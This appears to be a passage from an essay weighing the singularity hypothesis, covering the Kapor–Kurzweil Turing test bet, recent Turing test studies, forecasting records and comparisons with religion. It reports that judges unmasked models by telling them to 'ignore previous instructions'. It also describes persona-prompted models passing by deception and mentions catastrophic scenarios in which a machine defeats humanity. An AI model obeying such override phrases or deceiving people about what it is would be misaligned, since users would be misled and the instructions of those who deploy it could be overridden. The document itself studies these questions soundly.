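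Kapor offered very little evidence for this. He pointed to the curves, but he didn't say what was wrong with them, and he said that no figures would change his view of what lay behind them. This is a debunking argument, and the faults that Hofstadter and Kelly found in Kurzweil's charts would be faults whatever his motive was. Kapor was also talking about a moment when everything changes beyond imagining, which is closer to Vinge's prediction horizon than to Good's feedback loop. (Whether a resemblance to religion counts against a claim at all is a separate question.)

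The comparison also fails in one respect, because supporters of intelligent design rarely name an observation that would prove them wrong, whereas Kurzweil had bet Kapor money that a machine would do a particular thing by a particular year. O'Keefe reports that Kurzweil answered that his outlook is about math and not religion. That doesn't settle much either, because the mathematics of a curve can't show that the curve will continue.

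### Kapor's case against a talking machine

In 2002, Kapor bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. O'Keefe describes the bet as being about human-level consciousness, but its terms cover only conversation. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange typed messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if the judges can't reliably tell which is which.

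Kapor gave his reasons in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002). He began with the breadth of the test, in which a judge may ask about anything in human experience and jump between art, science and personal history. He could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because both depend on recalling facts. (IBM's Watson won at *Jeopardy!* in 2011.) He thought it much less likely that a machine could combine things in new ways. Like Hofstadter, he suspected that those who expect machines to catch up soon underestimate people.

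Kapor's central argument was that human experience depends on having a body, constant contact with one's surroundings, feelings that shape what one can think, and consciousness. A computer has no body, sense organs, feelings or awareness, so he argued that it cannot have human experiences. He concluded that it could not fool a smart judge determined to expose it by asking about those experiences.

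That conclusion also depends on the premise that nobody can talk convincingly about an experience without having had it. This is false as a general rule, since novelists write convincingly about battles they never fought after reading the accounts of people who did. But novelists have bodies and feelings of their own to draw on, and Kapor argued that reading would not be enough for a machine. He took Kurzweil's plan to be that the computer would learn from scanned books. Kapor argued that most of what people know about physical and emotional life is tacit and has never been written down. He therefore expected that a machine that had absorbed a whole library would still be an "idiot savant", and that the judge would identify it by the gaps in its knowledge.

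Kapor also doubted Kurzweil's plan to scan the brain and copy its methods. He said nobody knew whether information processing was all that mattered in a brain, given how closely the brain works with the hormones that regulate emotion. Scientists had once compared the brain to a telephone switchboard, and he expected the comparison with a computer to be abandoned too. He also said AI had a history of over-optimism. Investors in the 1980s had backed expert systems, programs meant to match human specialists, and the companies failed when the programs worked only in narrow domains.

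Kurzweil replied on his website that machines would have bodies too, whether real or virtual. He agreed that emotion was at least as basic as cognition and said that understanding it would be the main aim of reverse-engineering the brain. He also agreed with Kapor about expert systems, but expected future machines to work by recognising patterns. He found Kapor's point about book learning the most compelling, and replied that machines would also learn by dealing with people and observing human interaction online.

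Kurzweil's best reply was about consciousness. He distinguished having inner experience from behaving like a conscious being, for instance by describing oneself, and pointed out that the Turing test measures only behaviour. Kapor could therefore be right that computers feel nothing and still lose the bet. Kurzweil's other replies were mostly promises about machines that nobody had built.

Neither Kapor nor Kurzweil foresaw how the best conversational programs would be built. Developers made large language models without scanning brains and trained them mainly on text, the method Kapor thought would fail. He was probably right that much human knowledge is tacit, but people also write a great deal about their bodies and feelings, and a system can learn from this writing how people talk about them.

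### The rules of the wager

*Bet 1*, the wager's page on the Long Bets site, lists stakes of $20,000. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

Turing left many details of his test open, so Kurzweil and Kapor needed their own rules, which *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out. The two men, or their representatives, sit on a committee with a third member they choose together. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", who must not know the judges and who try to come across as human. Each judge interviews the computer and each foil by text for two hours apiece, for a total of eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial. The computer and the foils may invent life stories. The judges' intelligence must not be enhanced by machines, so a judge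 presumably could not run the transcripts through detection software.

The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

Ranking is the harder condition. Suppose a computer were indistinguishable from the foils, so that the judges ranked all four candidates at random and named the lowest as the machine. It would meet both conditions in only 9 trials out of 16, or 56 per cent. The rules require at least three trials in a session but don't specify how many the computer must pass, and the committee's choice on this point could decide the bet. If the trials are independent, this computer would have an 18 per cent chance of passing all three, a 59 per cent chance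 of passing at least two, and a 92 per cent chance of passing at least one.

Kurzweil also has more than one chance, because he wins if any computer passes before the end of 2029. Either man can call a session before 2029 if he raises the money for it, although the Long Now Foundation does not have to run more than two of these early sessions.

### Recent Turing tests

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who worked together at the University of California San Diego, released the best-known experiment in 2025. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the published version, adds a longer test. In the original studies, a judge typed to a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes and then chose which was human. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, took turns as judges and as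 the human witnesses. Over 1,023 games, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56 per cent of the time. The researchers had told both models to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without that persona, GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent of its games and LLaMa won 38 per cent.

In the longer test, every game ran for 15 minutes. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, but it had replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, so we can't tell whether the extra time helped the judges against OpenAI's systems. LLaMa gives a fairer comparison, since it used the same persona against judges from the same recruitment site. It won 65 per cent of those games at five minutes and 56 per cent at 15. With about 150 games in each condition, that drop could easily be chance.

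The five-minute format is a convention. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's figures of five minutes and 70 per cent come from his prediction about machines around the year 2000, not from his criterion for passing. It also describes a much larger and easier game in which 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with one partner, human or machine. They identified 60 per cent of the bots.

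Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the test that comes closest to the wager's length. In May 2026, 36 people in Finland played games of 30 to 100 minutes in Finnish, with ChatGPT 5.2 as the machine. Seventeen judges identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen had expected the machine to fail, because Finnish makes up little of its training data and everyday Finnish differs considerably from written Finnish. With so few games, the test could have missed a moderate ability to spot the machine. The questioning was also less thorough than the games' length suggests, since each judge asked only about five questions on average while also answering someone else's.

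These experiments also test Kapor's advice that the judge should probe human experience. Jones and Bergen found that questions about it were among the least effective, and suggested that this was because the training data contain plenty of text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. In Finland, judges who looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories, feelings and tastes, did slightly better than chance. Those who trusted colloquial language did clearly worse than chance, because the model wrote it so well.

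An earlier test that Segersven and Henttonen describe, in which the judges were rock climbers, gives Kapor more support. The model's answers got the facts and slang of climbing right, but they were unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training. Judges who know one kind of bodily experience well still seem able to find gaps that general questions miss. The wager's committee may choose such judges and gives them two hours.

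Software can detect differences between humans and successful imitations that people miss. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) asked software to pick out the human in 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The human judges had been right in 55 per cent of these pairs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78 per cent and the commercial detector GPTZero in 89 per cent, though both are newer than the models they were judging and may have learned from their output. Kapor's wager relies on unaided people, so these differences would help him only if the judges learned to see them.

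Kapor agreed to a test in text, which removes most signs of whether a participant has a body. A spoken test would help him more. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners took the best speech system for a person 38 per cent of the time in English, compared with 87 per cent for real speakers.

### Where the bet stands and what it can settle

None of these results decides the bet, which runs until the end of 2029. The wager's committee did not choose the judges, and no judge spent two hours with each candidate. Both men rejected a claim made in 2014 by the organisers of a London contest that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. The claim favoured Kurzweil's side, but according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he posted a transcript that showed the chatbot's weaknesses and said he expected a long period of dubious claims. Kurzweil has since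 kept 2029 as his predicted date, including in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

Forecasters favour Kurzweil. On a Metaculus question about the bet, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), 524 forecasters put the chance of a pass at 85 per cent. On a related question about a long test with well-informed, hostile judges, the median date was April 2029, which would leave him less than nine months to spare.

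If a machine passed the Turing test, it would refute Kapor's claim that a machine without human experience can't sustain a searching conversation. It would not show that the machine has experiences, and it would have no bearing on Kurzweil's motives. Kurzweil would conclude more from a pass. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes his expectation in 2005 that it would indicate "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans".

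Jones and Bergen's results make this hard to accept. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its win rate but made it no better at mathematics or programming. GPT-4o, without a persona, won 21 per cent of its games, while ELIZA, a 1960s program that matches keywords to stock replies, won 23 per cent. Some judges chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Jones told UC San Diego that the test is "a game about lying for the models". A two-hour test with expert judges would demand much more than a five-minute test with students, but it would still measure how well a machine passes for a person, not whether it can design machines better than people do, as Good's argument requires.

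If every computer fails the Turing test, Kapor wins the bet, but that wouldn't refute Good's argument. A machine might fail because it knew too much or had no convincing memory of being afraid on a cliff, and neither fault would stop it from designing a better chip. Kapor could collect the money for his charity in 2030 even if AI systems were already doing most of the work on their successors.

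## Whether the consequences and the date can be predicted

Kapor and Kurzweil could bet on a Turing test because judges can report a result by a fixed date. Critics complain that predictions of the singularity are not so definite. They argue that if nobody can foresee what superhuman machines would do, believers cannot predict paradise or extinction. They add that nobody can test a claim that has no observable consequences before the event.

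### Describing what nobody can know

Vinge stated his prediction horizon most strongly in a 1995 interview with Kelly for *Wired*. In the passage that Elon University reproduces, he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Taken literally, this rules out forecasts of immortality or extinction, as well as any assurance that the outcome will be harmless.

In *What about the Singularity?* (2006), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers imagined that his laboratory built a human-level AI on a Friday and left it running over the weekend at a million times human speed. In 72 hours it would live through more than 8,200 years and end up "somewhere unimaginable to us". He still suggested several endings: the machine might destroy humanity, leave, or decide to be God, though he thought it most likely to go insane from boredom. He can consistently call the outcome unimaginable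 and list these endings, because he is naming possibilities he can't exclude. But the list gives no reason to expect one frightening ending rather than another, so an advocate who confidently predicts one of them needs further argument.

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued in *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008) that such a story can escape scrutiny because its "bold incredibility pushes aside incredulity". If someone doubts a particular marvel, such as robots that repair the body from inside the bloodstream, a believer can always reply that a superhuman mind would find a way. The same reply could defend any marvel, so it is not evidence for any of them.

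In his 1993 paper, Vinge thought people could still make their best guesses about what lies beyond his horizon by considering what a strongly superhuman mind would be like, though he said he had only analogies to offer. He discussed human extinction, and a world in which human-level machines do lowly jobs such as signal processing. These guesses are coarse, and the objection rules them out only if coarse outcomes, and not just details, are unpredictable.

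### Expecting a winner without knowing the moves

Yudkowsky and others reply with an example from chess. A beginner playing a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the grandmaster. But the beginner can confidently predict that the grandmaster will win.

Chess ratings give an exact formula for predicting the result of a process while knowing almost nothing about its steps. If one player's rating is *d* points higher, that player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula uses no information about openings or tactics.

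But chess players have a known goal. If a spectator didn't know whether a grandmaster wanted to win or to lose quickly to please a child, the spectator could predict that the grandmaster would probably succeed, but not who would win. Likewise, superhuman skill alone implies neither paradise nor extinction. Those who expect a catastrophe add that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without human interference. That may be right, but it is a premise about goals, and chess provides no evidence for it.

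Chess also has fixed rules, and ratings come from many past games played under them. There is no such record of contests between people and superhuman machines in the wider world, which has no list of legal moves. A machine might find moves that its opponents didn't know existed, which would make its methods harder to foresee and its success more likely. But greater skill doesn't always win. Two competent adults will draw every game of noughts and crosses, nobody can predict a fair coin better than chance, and a grandmaster who starts without a queen may lose to a good club player. The analogy therefore refutes the claim that people can't predict a result without knowing the steps that lead to it. To predict a particular result, an advocate still has to say what goal the machine has, what it starts with, and how much skill matters in the contest.

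In *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson, 2008), Scott Aaronson also questioned the horizon, doubting that future minds would be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. He compared minds to models of computation. A Turing machine, which has unlimited memory, can compute things that a machine with a fixed memory cannot. But past a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other, if sometimes slowly, so there is a ceiling on what machines can compute. Aaronson concluded that people might be able to follow superhuman history by replaying it in extreme slow motion.

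This is a good argument against unknowability in principle, but it helps little in practice. At ten thousand times human speed, one day of the machine's thought would take a person 27 years to replay. The theory also assumes that the simulator has as much time and memory as it needs. And a person could work through every step of a chess program with pencil and paper without seeing why its move was good.

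### Tests before the event

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, count conditional claims such as Good's as genuine predictions, because believing them changes what one expects of the future. A machine that met Good's definition and then failed to design anything better would refute his claim. But they admit that evidence is generally missing in this field, since the predictions concern a machine that nobody knows how to build. A claim that a singularity will happen *some day* is even harder to test, because no number of uneventful years can refute it.

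Vagueness makes this worse. The software engineer Grady Booch, an IBM Fellow, rejected fears of superintelligent machines in an *IEEE Software* column; the column's abstract calls them "at best unfounded and at worst misleading" (Booch, 2015). A fear can be unfounded because the evidence goes against it, or because nobody has stated it precisely enough to test. Claims about the singularity have often had the second fault. *The Singularity*, a special report from *IEEE Spectrum*, describes a movement that had developed into "an array of competing hypotheses and scenarios" (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008). Armstrong and Sotala give the example of a forecast of an "Omega point" in 2040, which leaves readers to work out what would count as one.

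Sceptics can be imprecise too. Gary Marcus's *AGI will not happen in your lifetime* takes its title from Booch's view of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, disagreed and thought AGI quite possible before 2100. "Your lifetime" ends at a different date for every reader, so Booch's forecast is almost as hard to check as a forecast of the Omega point.

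Vinge tried to describe what people should see before the singularity. He expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs and radical ideas to spread faster. These are weak tests, since ordinary computers and the internet would produce both effects without an intelligence explosion. He also expected the singularity to become a larger concern as it approached, yet possibly to surprise even the researchers who caused it. That description fits both a long period of warning and no warning at all.

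Recent forecasters have done better. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that originally used measurements of AI coding ability to predict the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone would come well before a superhuman machine, and people could argue about it using evidence from a real company. *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, reports a pilot study of how experts would interpret signs that AI was speeding up AI research. METR found that people still disagreed about what existing measurements imply.

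The hypothesis also depends on the returns to research, *r*, which researchers can estimate from things they can measure now. If AI did more and more of the work and *r* stayed well below 1, confidence in a software explosion should fall. This test is not decisive, because *r* might change when machines replace human researchers altogether, but it makes the untestability objection much weaker against a model with numerical predictions. The objection remains strong against a singularity with no date or definition.

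### Having no counterargument

In 2006 Hofstadter worried that scientists had found no serious arguments against the singularity. Aaronson argued that this should trouble people less the further ahead they look, because researchers approaching a distant goal may discover an unforeseen reason why it was the wrong goal. He couldn't say what would make copying brains into computers look foolish, but he expected such a discovery to be more likely the further away the goal was. If each decade brings a 10 per cent chance of an unforeseen and fatal objection, a plan has a 90 per cent chance of surviving one decade, 73 per cent of surviving three, and 35 per cent of surviving a century.

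This is a reason to trust plans for distant events less, but it doesn't show how distant those events are. Aaronson's own guess for human-level AI was "many more centuries or millennia", which he gave only as what he would say if forced to answer. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson had mistaken his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that heavier-than-air flight looked fifty years off or impossible both a century before it was achieved and five years before. Yudkowsky's logic was right. Unforeseen discoveries can remove obstacles as well as create them, and someone who doesn't know how to build AI can't tell how long it will take.

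### The predicted dates

| Forecaster | Prediction | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | Explosive progress in science from about 1978 | Failed |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine more likely than not by 2000 | Failed |
| Moravec, as Vinge reported him in 1993 | Hardware equal to the brain 10 to 40 years after 1992 | Met on one estimate of the brain, disputed on others |
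| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open until the end of 2030 |
| Kurzweil | AI that can do everything a person can by 2029, Singularity in 2045 | Not yet due |

Even a hardware forecast like Moravec's is hard to score. In the 2008 special report, John Horgan multiplied a quadrillion synapses by ten signals a second to get 10 quadrillion operations a second for a human brain. Fujitsu's K computer reached that speed in 2011, well inside Moravec's range. But the neurobiologist Steven Rose told Horgan that the brain also computes at scales above and below the neuron, so its power may be many orders of magnitude greater.

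Knowing the hardware date is also not enough to predict when AI will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", which takes money and labour, from progress by insight, which needs an idea that nobody has had. People can forecast grind fairly well, as when planning a video game's release, but they have no good method for forecasting insight. A forecaster who predicts a thinking machine from faster chips must first show that no new insight is needed, and many don't. Vinge was more careful, since he expected the software to need many false starts and to arrive only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain.

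Vinge's thirty-year deadline passed in 2023. His wider range, 2005 to 2030, has not ended, but the years that have already passed make it less likely to prove right. Suppose that someone in 1993 had given it a 90 per cent chance, spread evenly from the start of 2005 to the end of 2030, and had left 10 per cent for later or never. By October 2026, with about a sixth of the range left, the passage of time alone would have cut the 90 per cent to about 60. Rapid progress in AI is a reason to raise that figure.

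Kurzweil's supporters point to his earlier record. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* gives his own marks for 108 predictions in his 1999 book: 89 "entirely correct", 13 "essentially correct", three partly correct, two ten years off and one wrong. Luu's *Futurist predictions* traces a widely repeated score of 86 per cent to a count of 147 predictions, of which 115 were correct and 12 were off by a year or two. Counting only the correct ones gives 78 per cent. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, some independent estimates are much lower. *IEEE Spectrum* found the scoring "difficult and contentious", and forecasters shouldn't mark their own work. Even if his predictions about computers scored highly under fair marking, they would be only indirect evidence for 2045, because none of them involved machines that design their successors.

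### The Maes–Garreau claim

Many people suspect that forecasters choose dates that would let them escape death. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, suggested this in a 1993 talk in Linz called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". According to a later account by her colleague Rodney Brooks, she found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted that people would download their minds into computers, and compared the predicted years with the years in which the forecasters would turn seventy. Brooks said the years matched in every case.

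Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data. *The Maes-Garreau Point* (Kelly, 2007) gathers a new set of singularity predictions and proposes a law that most favourable predictions about future technology will fall within the forecaster's lifetime. Kelly named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope. His chart supports the law poorly. Only half of his cases fit, and he had to assume that everyone would live to 100, so a 40-year-old's prediction would fit if its date was up to sixty years away. The law is also a weaker claim than Maes's, because she reported dates close to the end of the forecaster's life, not merely within it.

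Armstrong and Sotala tested the stronger version with a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, for instance by taking the midpoint of a range. For 55 predictions, the researchers could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 of the 55 dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the expected death. About 17 per cent would have done so by chance if the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after, so the result gives little support for the effect.

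The Singularity Institute promoted the idea of an intelligence explosion, so it had an interest in this result, although the researchers published the data for others to check. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a separate analysis of a later version of the data. If people set their dates by their own deaths, older forecasters should expect AI in fewer years than younger ones. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero. AI Impacts sensibly adds that human-level AI wouldn't directly save anyone's life, whereas mind uploading might, so Maes could still be right about the uploading predictions she collected, which nobody has tested properly.

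The database gave more support to the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Of the 95 predicted dates, 34 were 16 to 25 years after the prediction. A cynic would say that a date this far off makes a researcher's work sound relevant without risking embarrassment before the researcher retires. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern, but that is a small sample, and only fairly short forecasts had had time to fail.

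Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions followed this pattern no less than amateurs' did. Many writers have repeated this finding, but it is unreliable. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts, later found that they had misread a spreadsheet column as recording whether people were experts, when it recorded how people reached their predictions. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The mistake doesn't affect the test about lifetimes or their more general reason for distrusting experts here, which is that people learn to judge well from repeated cases and quick feedback, and forecasters of the first human-level AI have neither.

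### The record of cautious forecasters

The people who expected slow progress have been wrong as well. Hofstadter's forecast of centuries is one example, but single guesses prove little. Better evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which in 2022 asked 169 specialists and "superforecasters" (people with records of unusually accurate prediction) for forecasts about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to be settled. AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the specialists had given a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across four AI benchmarks, the specialists gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

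These forecasters overestimated progress in carbon capture. They expected machines to capture 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Their excessive caution therefore looks specific to AI, at least among the few subjects covered.

The institute has since asked a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters for regular predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of these fall far short of AI company leaders' claims of imminent superintelligence. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14 per cent in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's post *What Experts and Superforecasters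 Think About the Future of AI* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader of that post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, but earlier models had solved three between them, so the jump was smaller than the scores suggest.

An AI model came close to another year-end forecast while the survey was still open. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel predicted the length of the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.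 This didn't prove the forecast wrong, but it was only 18 minutes below it with more than seven months of the year left.

In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. A system counted as AGI only if it outperformed a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If the panel does come to agree, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. People often quote 2050 without that condition. For experts, an 80 per cent chance of agreement and a 50 per cent chance that it would come by 2050 multiply to roughly a 40 per cent chance of agreement by 2050.

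### Errors in both directions

Enthusiasts have predicted dates that were too early, and cautious forecasters have been surprised by how fast AI improved, but the two groups were mostly forecasting different things. Good was wrong about when a machine would surpass people at everything, while the panel was wrong about scores on particular tests. One person could make both mistakes if test scores rise quickly while the last few abilities such a machine needs take decades to develop.

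Failed early predictions are good evidence against the methods that produced them, and Good's prediction of 1978 was little more than a guess. But these failures don't show that the machine is still far away. Armstrong and Sotala conclude that people should be much less certain about any date, and that uncertainty leaves a wide range of possible dates, including some early ones.

The recent surprises count against confident forecasts of slow progress, but they are weak evidence of an explosion. AI could beat expectations because companies spent more than forecasters expected, or because progress followed a steady exponential that forecasters underestimated. Good's loop requires progress to speed up because machines are doing the research, and a high score on a programming test doesn't show whether people or machines did the research behind it.

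Deferring to the most accurate forecasters would not resolve the long-range question either. In the 2022 study, accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks. Skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores may not carry over to an event with no precedent. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that AI researchers gave about a 50 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion once machines can do every task. 80,000 Hours distrusts the survey's specific numbers, partly because research and forecasting are different skills. The 50 per cent figure is an estimate of Good's conditional claim, and nobody has a record of accuracy on that claim because no machine has yet met the condition.

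## The comparison with religion

Because nobody can yet test Good's claim directly, many critics have instead asked what kind of belief the singularity is, and several, including Kapor, have called it religious. Scholars of religion have developed the comparison in detail, often without intending it as an insult. It fits much of Kurzweil's writing but is a poor fit for Good's argument.

### An old hope

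Before electronic computers existed, people already hoped to leave their bodies behind. The political philosopher John Gray compares this hope to Gnosticism, a family of ancient religious movements that taught that the spirit must escape from matter. Callahan's *A Vision of the Future* (2015) reproduces a passage in which Gray discusses the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, who in the 1920s expected people to stop being biological organisms. Bernal thought humanity might become masses of atoms communicating by radiation, and might finally turn into light. The contents page of Gray's *Seven Types of Atheism* lists transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology, as "techno-monotheism".

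By the 2000s engineers were making the comparison too. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture*, the editorial in its 2008 special report, explains why people called the singularity "the rapture of the geeks". The nickname likens the geeks' hope of uploading their minds into a virtual paradise to the belief of many American evangelicals that Christ will lift the faithful into heaven. In 2010 Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, saw "a new religion, expressed through an engineering culture". The Frailest Thing's *Jaron Lanier Wants to Secularize AI* quotes this but objects that the religion is far from new, since the historian David Noble had traced its roots much further back. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his early work on digital money, also judged the Singularity incoherent and basically religious, though he accepted that computers help improve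 computers.

The fullest recent attack is *More Everything Forever* (2025) by Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics. In its second chapter, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Becker accuses Kurzweil and his followers of holding an "ideology of technological salvation". According to Truthdig's *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, his targets also include Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos.

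### The features compared

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has studied the likeness most closely. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identifies three elements in early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. People feel alienated from the present world, they long for a heavenly new one, and they expect to live there in purified bodies. He finds all three in popular books on robotics, whose writers claim scientific authority for them. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds much the same story told about AI today, in which technology will repair a broken world, extend the life of the body and free the mind from matter.

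The table adds more features and separates three versions of the claim. The catastrophic version, which Yudkowsky now defends, is that an intelligence explosion would probably kill everyone.

| Feature | Kurzweil | Good | Catastrophic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent rupture in history | Fits | Partly: a rupture at no fixed time | Fits, but people can prevent it |
| Godlike power | Fits, and people share it | Weakly | Fits in strength only |
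| Salvation or damnation | Salvation | Mentioned in passing | Mostly damnation |
| Escape from death | Central | Absent | A hope if all goes well |
| Prophets and texts | Fits | Only through later readers | Fits |

In ancient texts such as the Book of Revelation, God has already settled how the world will end and will act soon. As Geraci explains in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Kurzweil and Moravec give this role to evolution, which they expect to defeat the limits of the body very soon. Kurzweil also treats the outcome as inevitable. Becker notices that he writes that we *will* saturate the universe with intelligence, where he could have written that we might choose to. Good's argument doesn't depend on a date. Those who expect a catastrophe often think it is close, but they try to prevent it, which would be pointless if it were preordained. (The Bible has warnings of this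 kind as well. When the people of Nineveh listen to Jonah, God spares the city.)

Kurzweil promises by far the most power. He expects machines, and the people who have merged with them, to turn the matter around them into computers until "the universe wakes up", and eventually to overcome gravity. Good's machine surpasses every person at intellectual work but is far from omnipotent. The catastrophic version of the hypothesis requires a machine strong enough to defeat humanity, but that machine wouldn't judge anyone. It would kill the people who predicted its arrival as well as those who dismissed the prediction.

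Good did write one sentence about salvation. Gray (2023), in *The human era is ending*, quotes the opening of the 1965 paper, where Good says that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Good's proviso that the machine must be docile suggests that a worse outcome is possible. Neither remark is a premise of his argument. Yudkowsky's wider outlook includes counterparts to both heaven and hell. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, reports that Yudkowsky's ambitions for humanity include "perfect health, immortality".

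Kurzweil's hopes come closest to religion where he writes about death. His father died of a heart attack at 57, when Kurzweil was 22. Kurzweil has kept 50 boxes of his father's letters, music and bills. He expects an AI to combine them with DNA from the grave and with memories that tiny robots will collect from his own brain. He says that talking to the result would be like talking to his father. Geraci is right to call this resurrection. Good's argument contains nothing like it, and *Waiting for the Rapture* admits that some versions of the singularity "dispense with the life-everlasting stuff".

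Kurzweil has also been compared to a prophet. Geraci points out that Kurzweil calls his work a "spiritual quest" and mentions the need for a new religion. Cannon (2014), in *Ray Kurzweil and the Postsecularization Hypothesis*, argues that Kurzweil chose his references to God deliberately, and takes Kurzweil's success as evidence that religion is evolving rather than dying. Good did not write like a prophet. He published his 1962 essay in a book he edited, subtitled *An Anthology of Partly-Baked Ideas*, and wrote in the essay that "it is often better to be stimulating and wrong than boring and right". Still, later writers, including Vinge, Gray and Becker, have quoted his 1965 paragraph so often that it has become a sort of scripture. Yudkowsky has devoted followers and a large body of writing, but Marx, Freud and Keynes had both too, so these features do little to separate religions from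 other schools of thought.

### Describing a culture and explaining a belief

People use the comparison with religion to describe a culture, to explain why its members believe in an intelligence explosion, or to argue that the belief is false. Only the last of these is an objection to the hypothesis.

Geraci (2024) mainly describes the belief in immortality through machines, and says in *Religion among Robots* that he neither supports nor rejects it. He thinks the belief deserves attention because it affects public money and policy. Kurzweil, for example, spoke to Congress in favour of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003, and a 2007 congressional report on nanotechnology discussed the Singularity.

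Geraci has less evidence of how many people share the belief. In a survey he promoted through a robotics website, 30 per cent of enthusiasts had read at least one book by Moravec, Kurzweil or a similar author, but people who read these books don't necessarily share the belief. He also visited the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, and many people there told him they had never discussed these claims before. He accepts that the promise of uploaded minds has no bearing on the details of robotics research.

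Whether the description is accurate depends on what counts as a religion. Geraci uses the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as the way people work out what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanist groups easily meet this definition, but arguably so do campaigners for animal rights and biologists who teach that humans evolved from apes. Geraci and Robinson suggest the narrower test of whether engineers advocate a transcendent future of cyborgs and uploaded, immortal minds, as Kurzweil does but Good doesn't.

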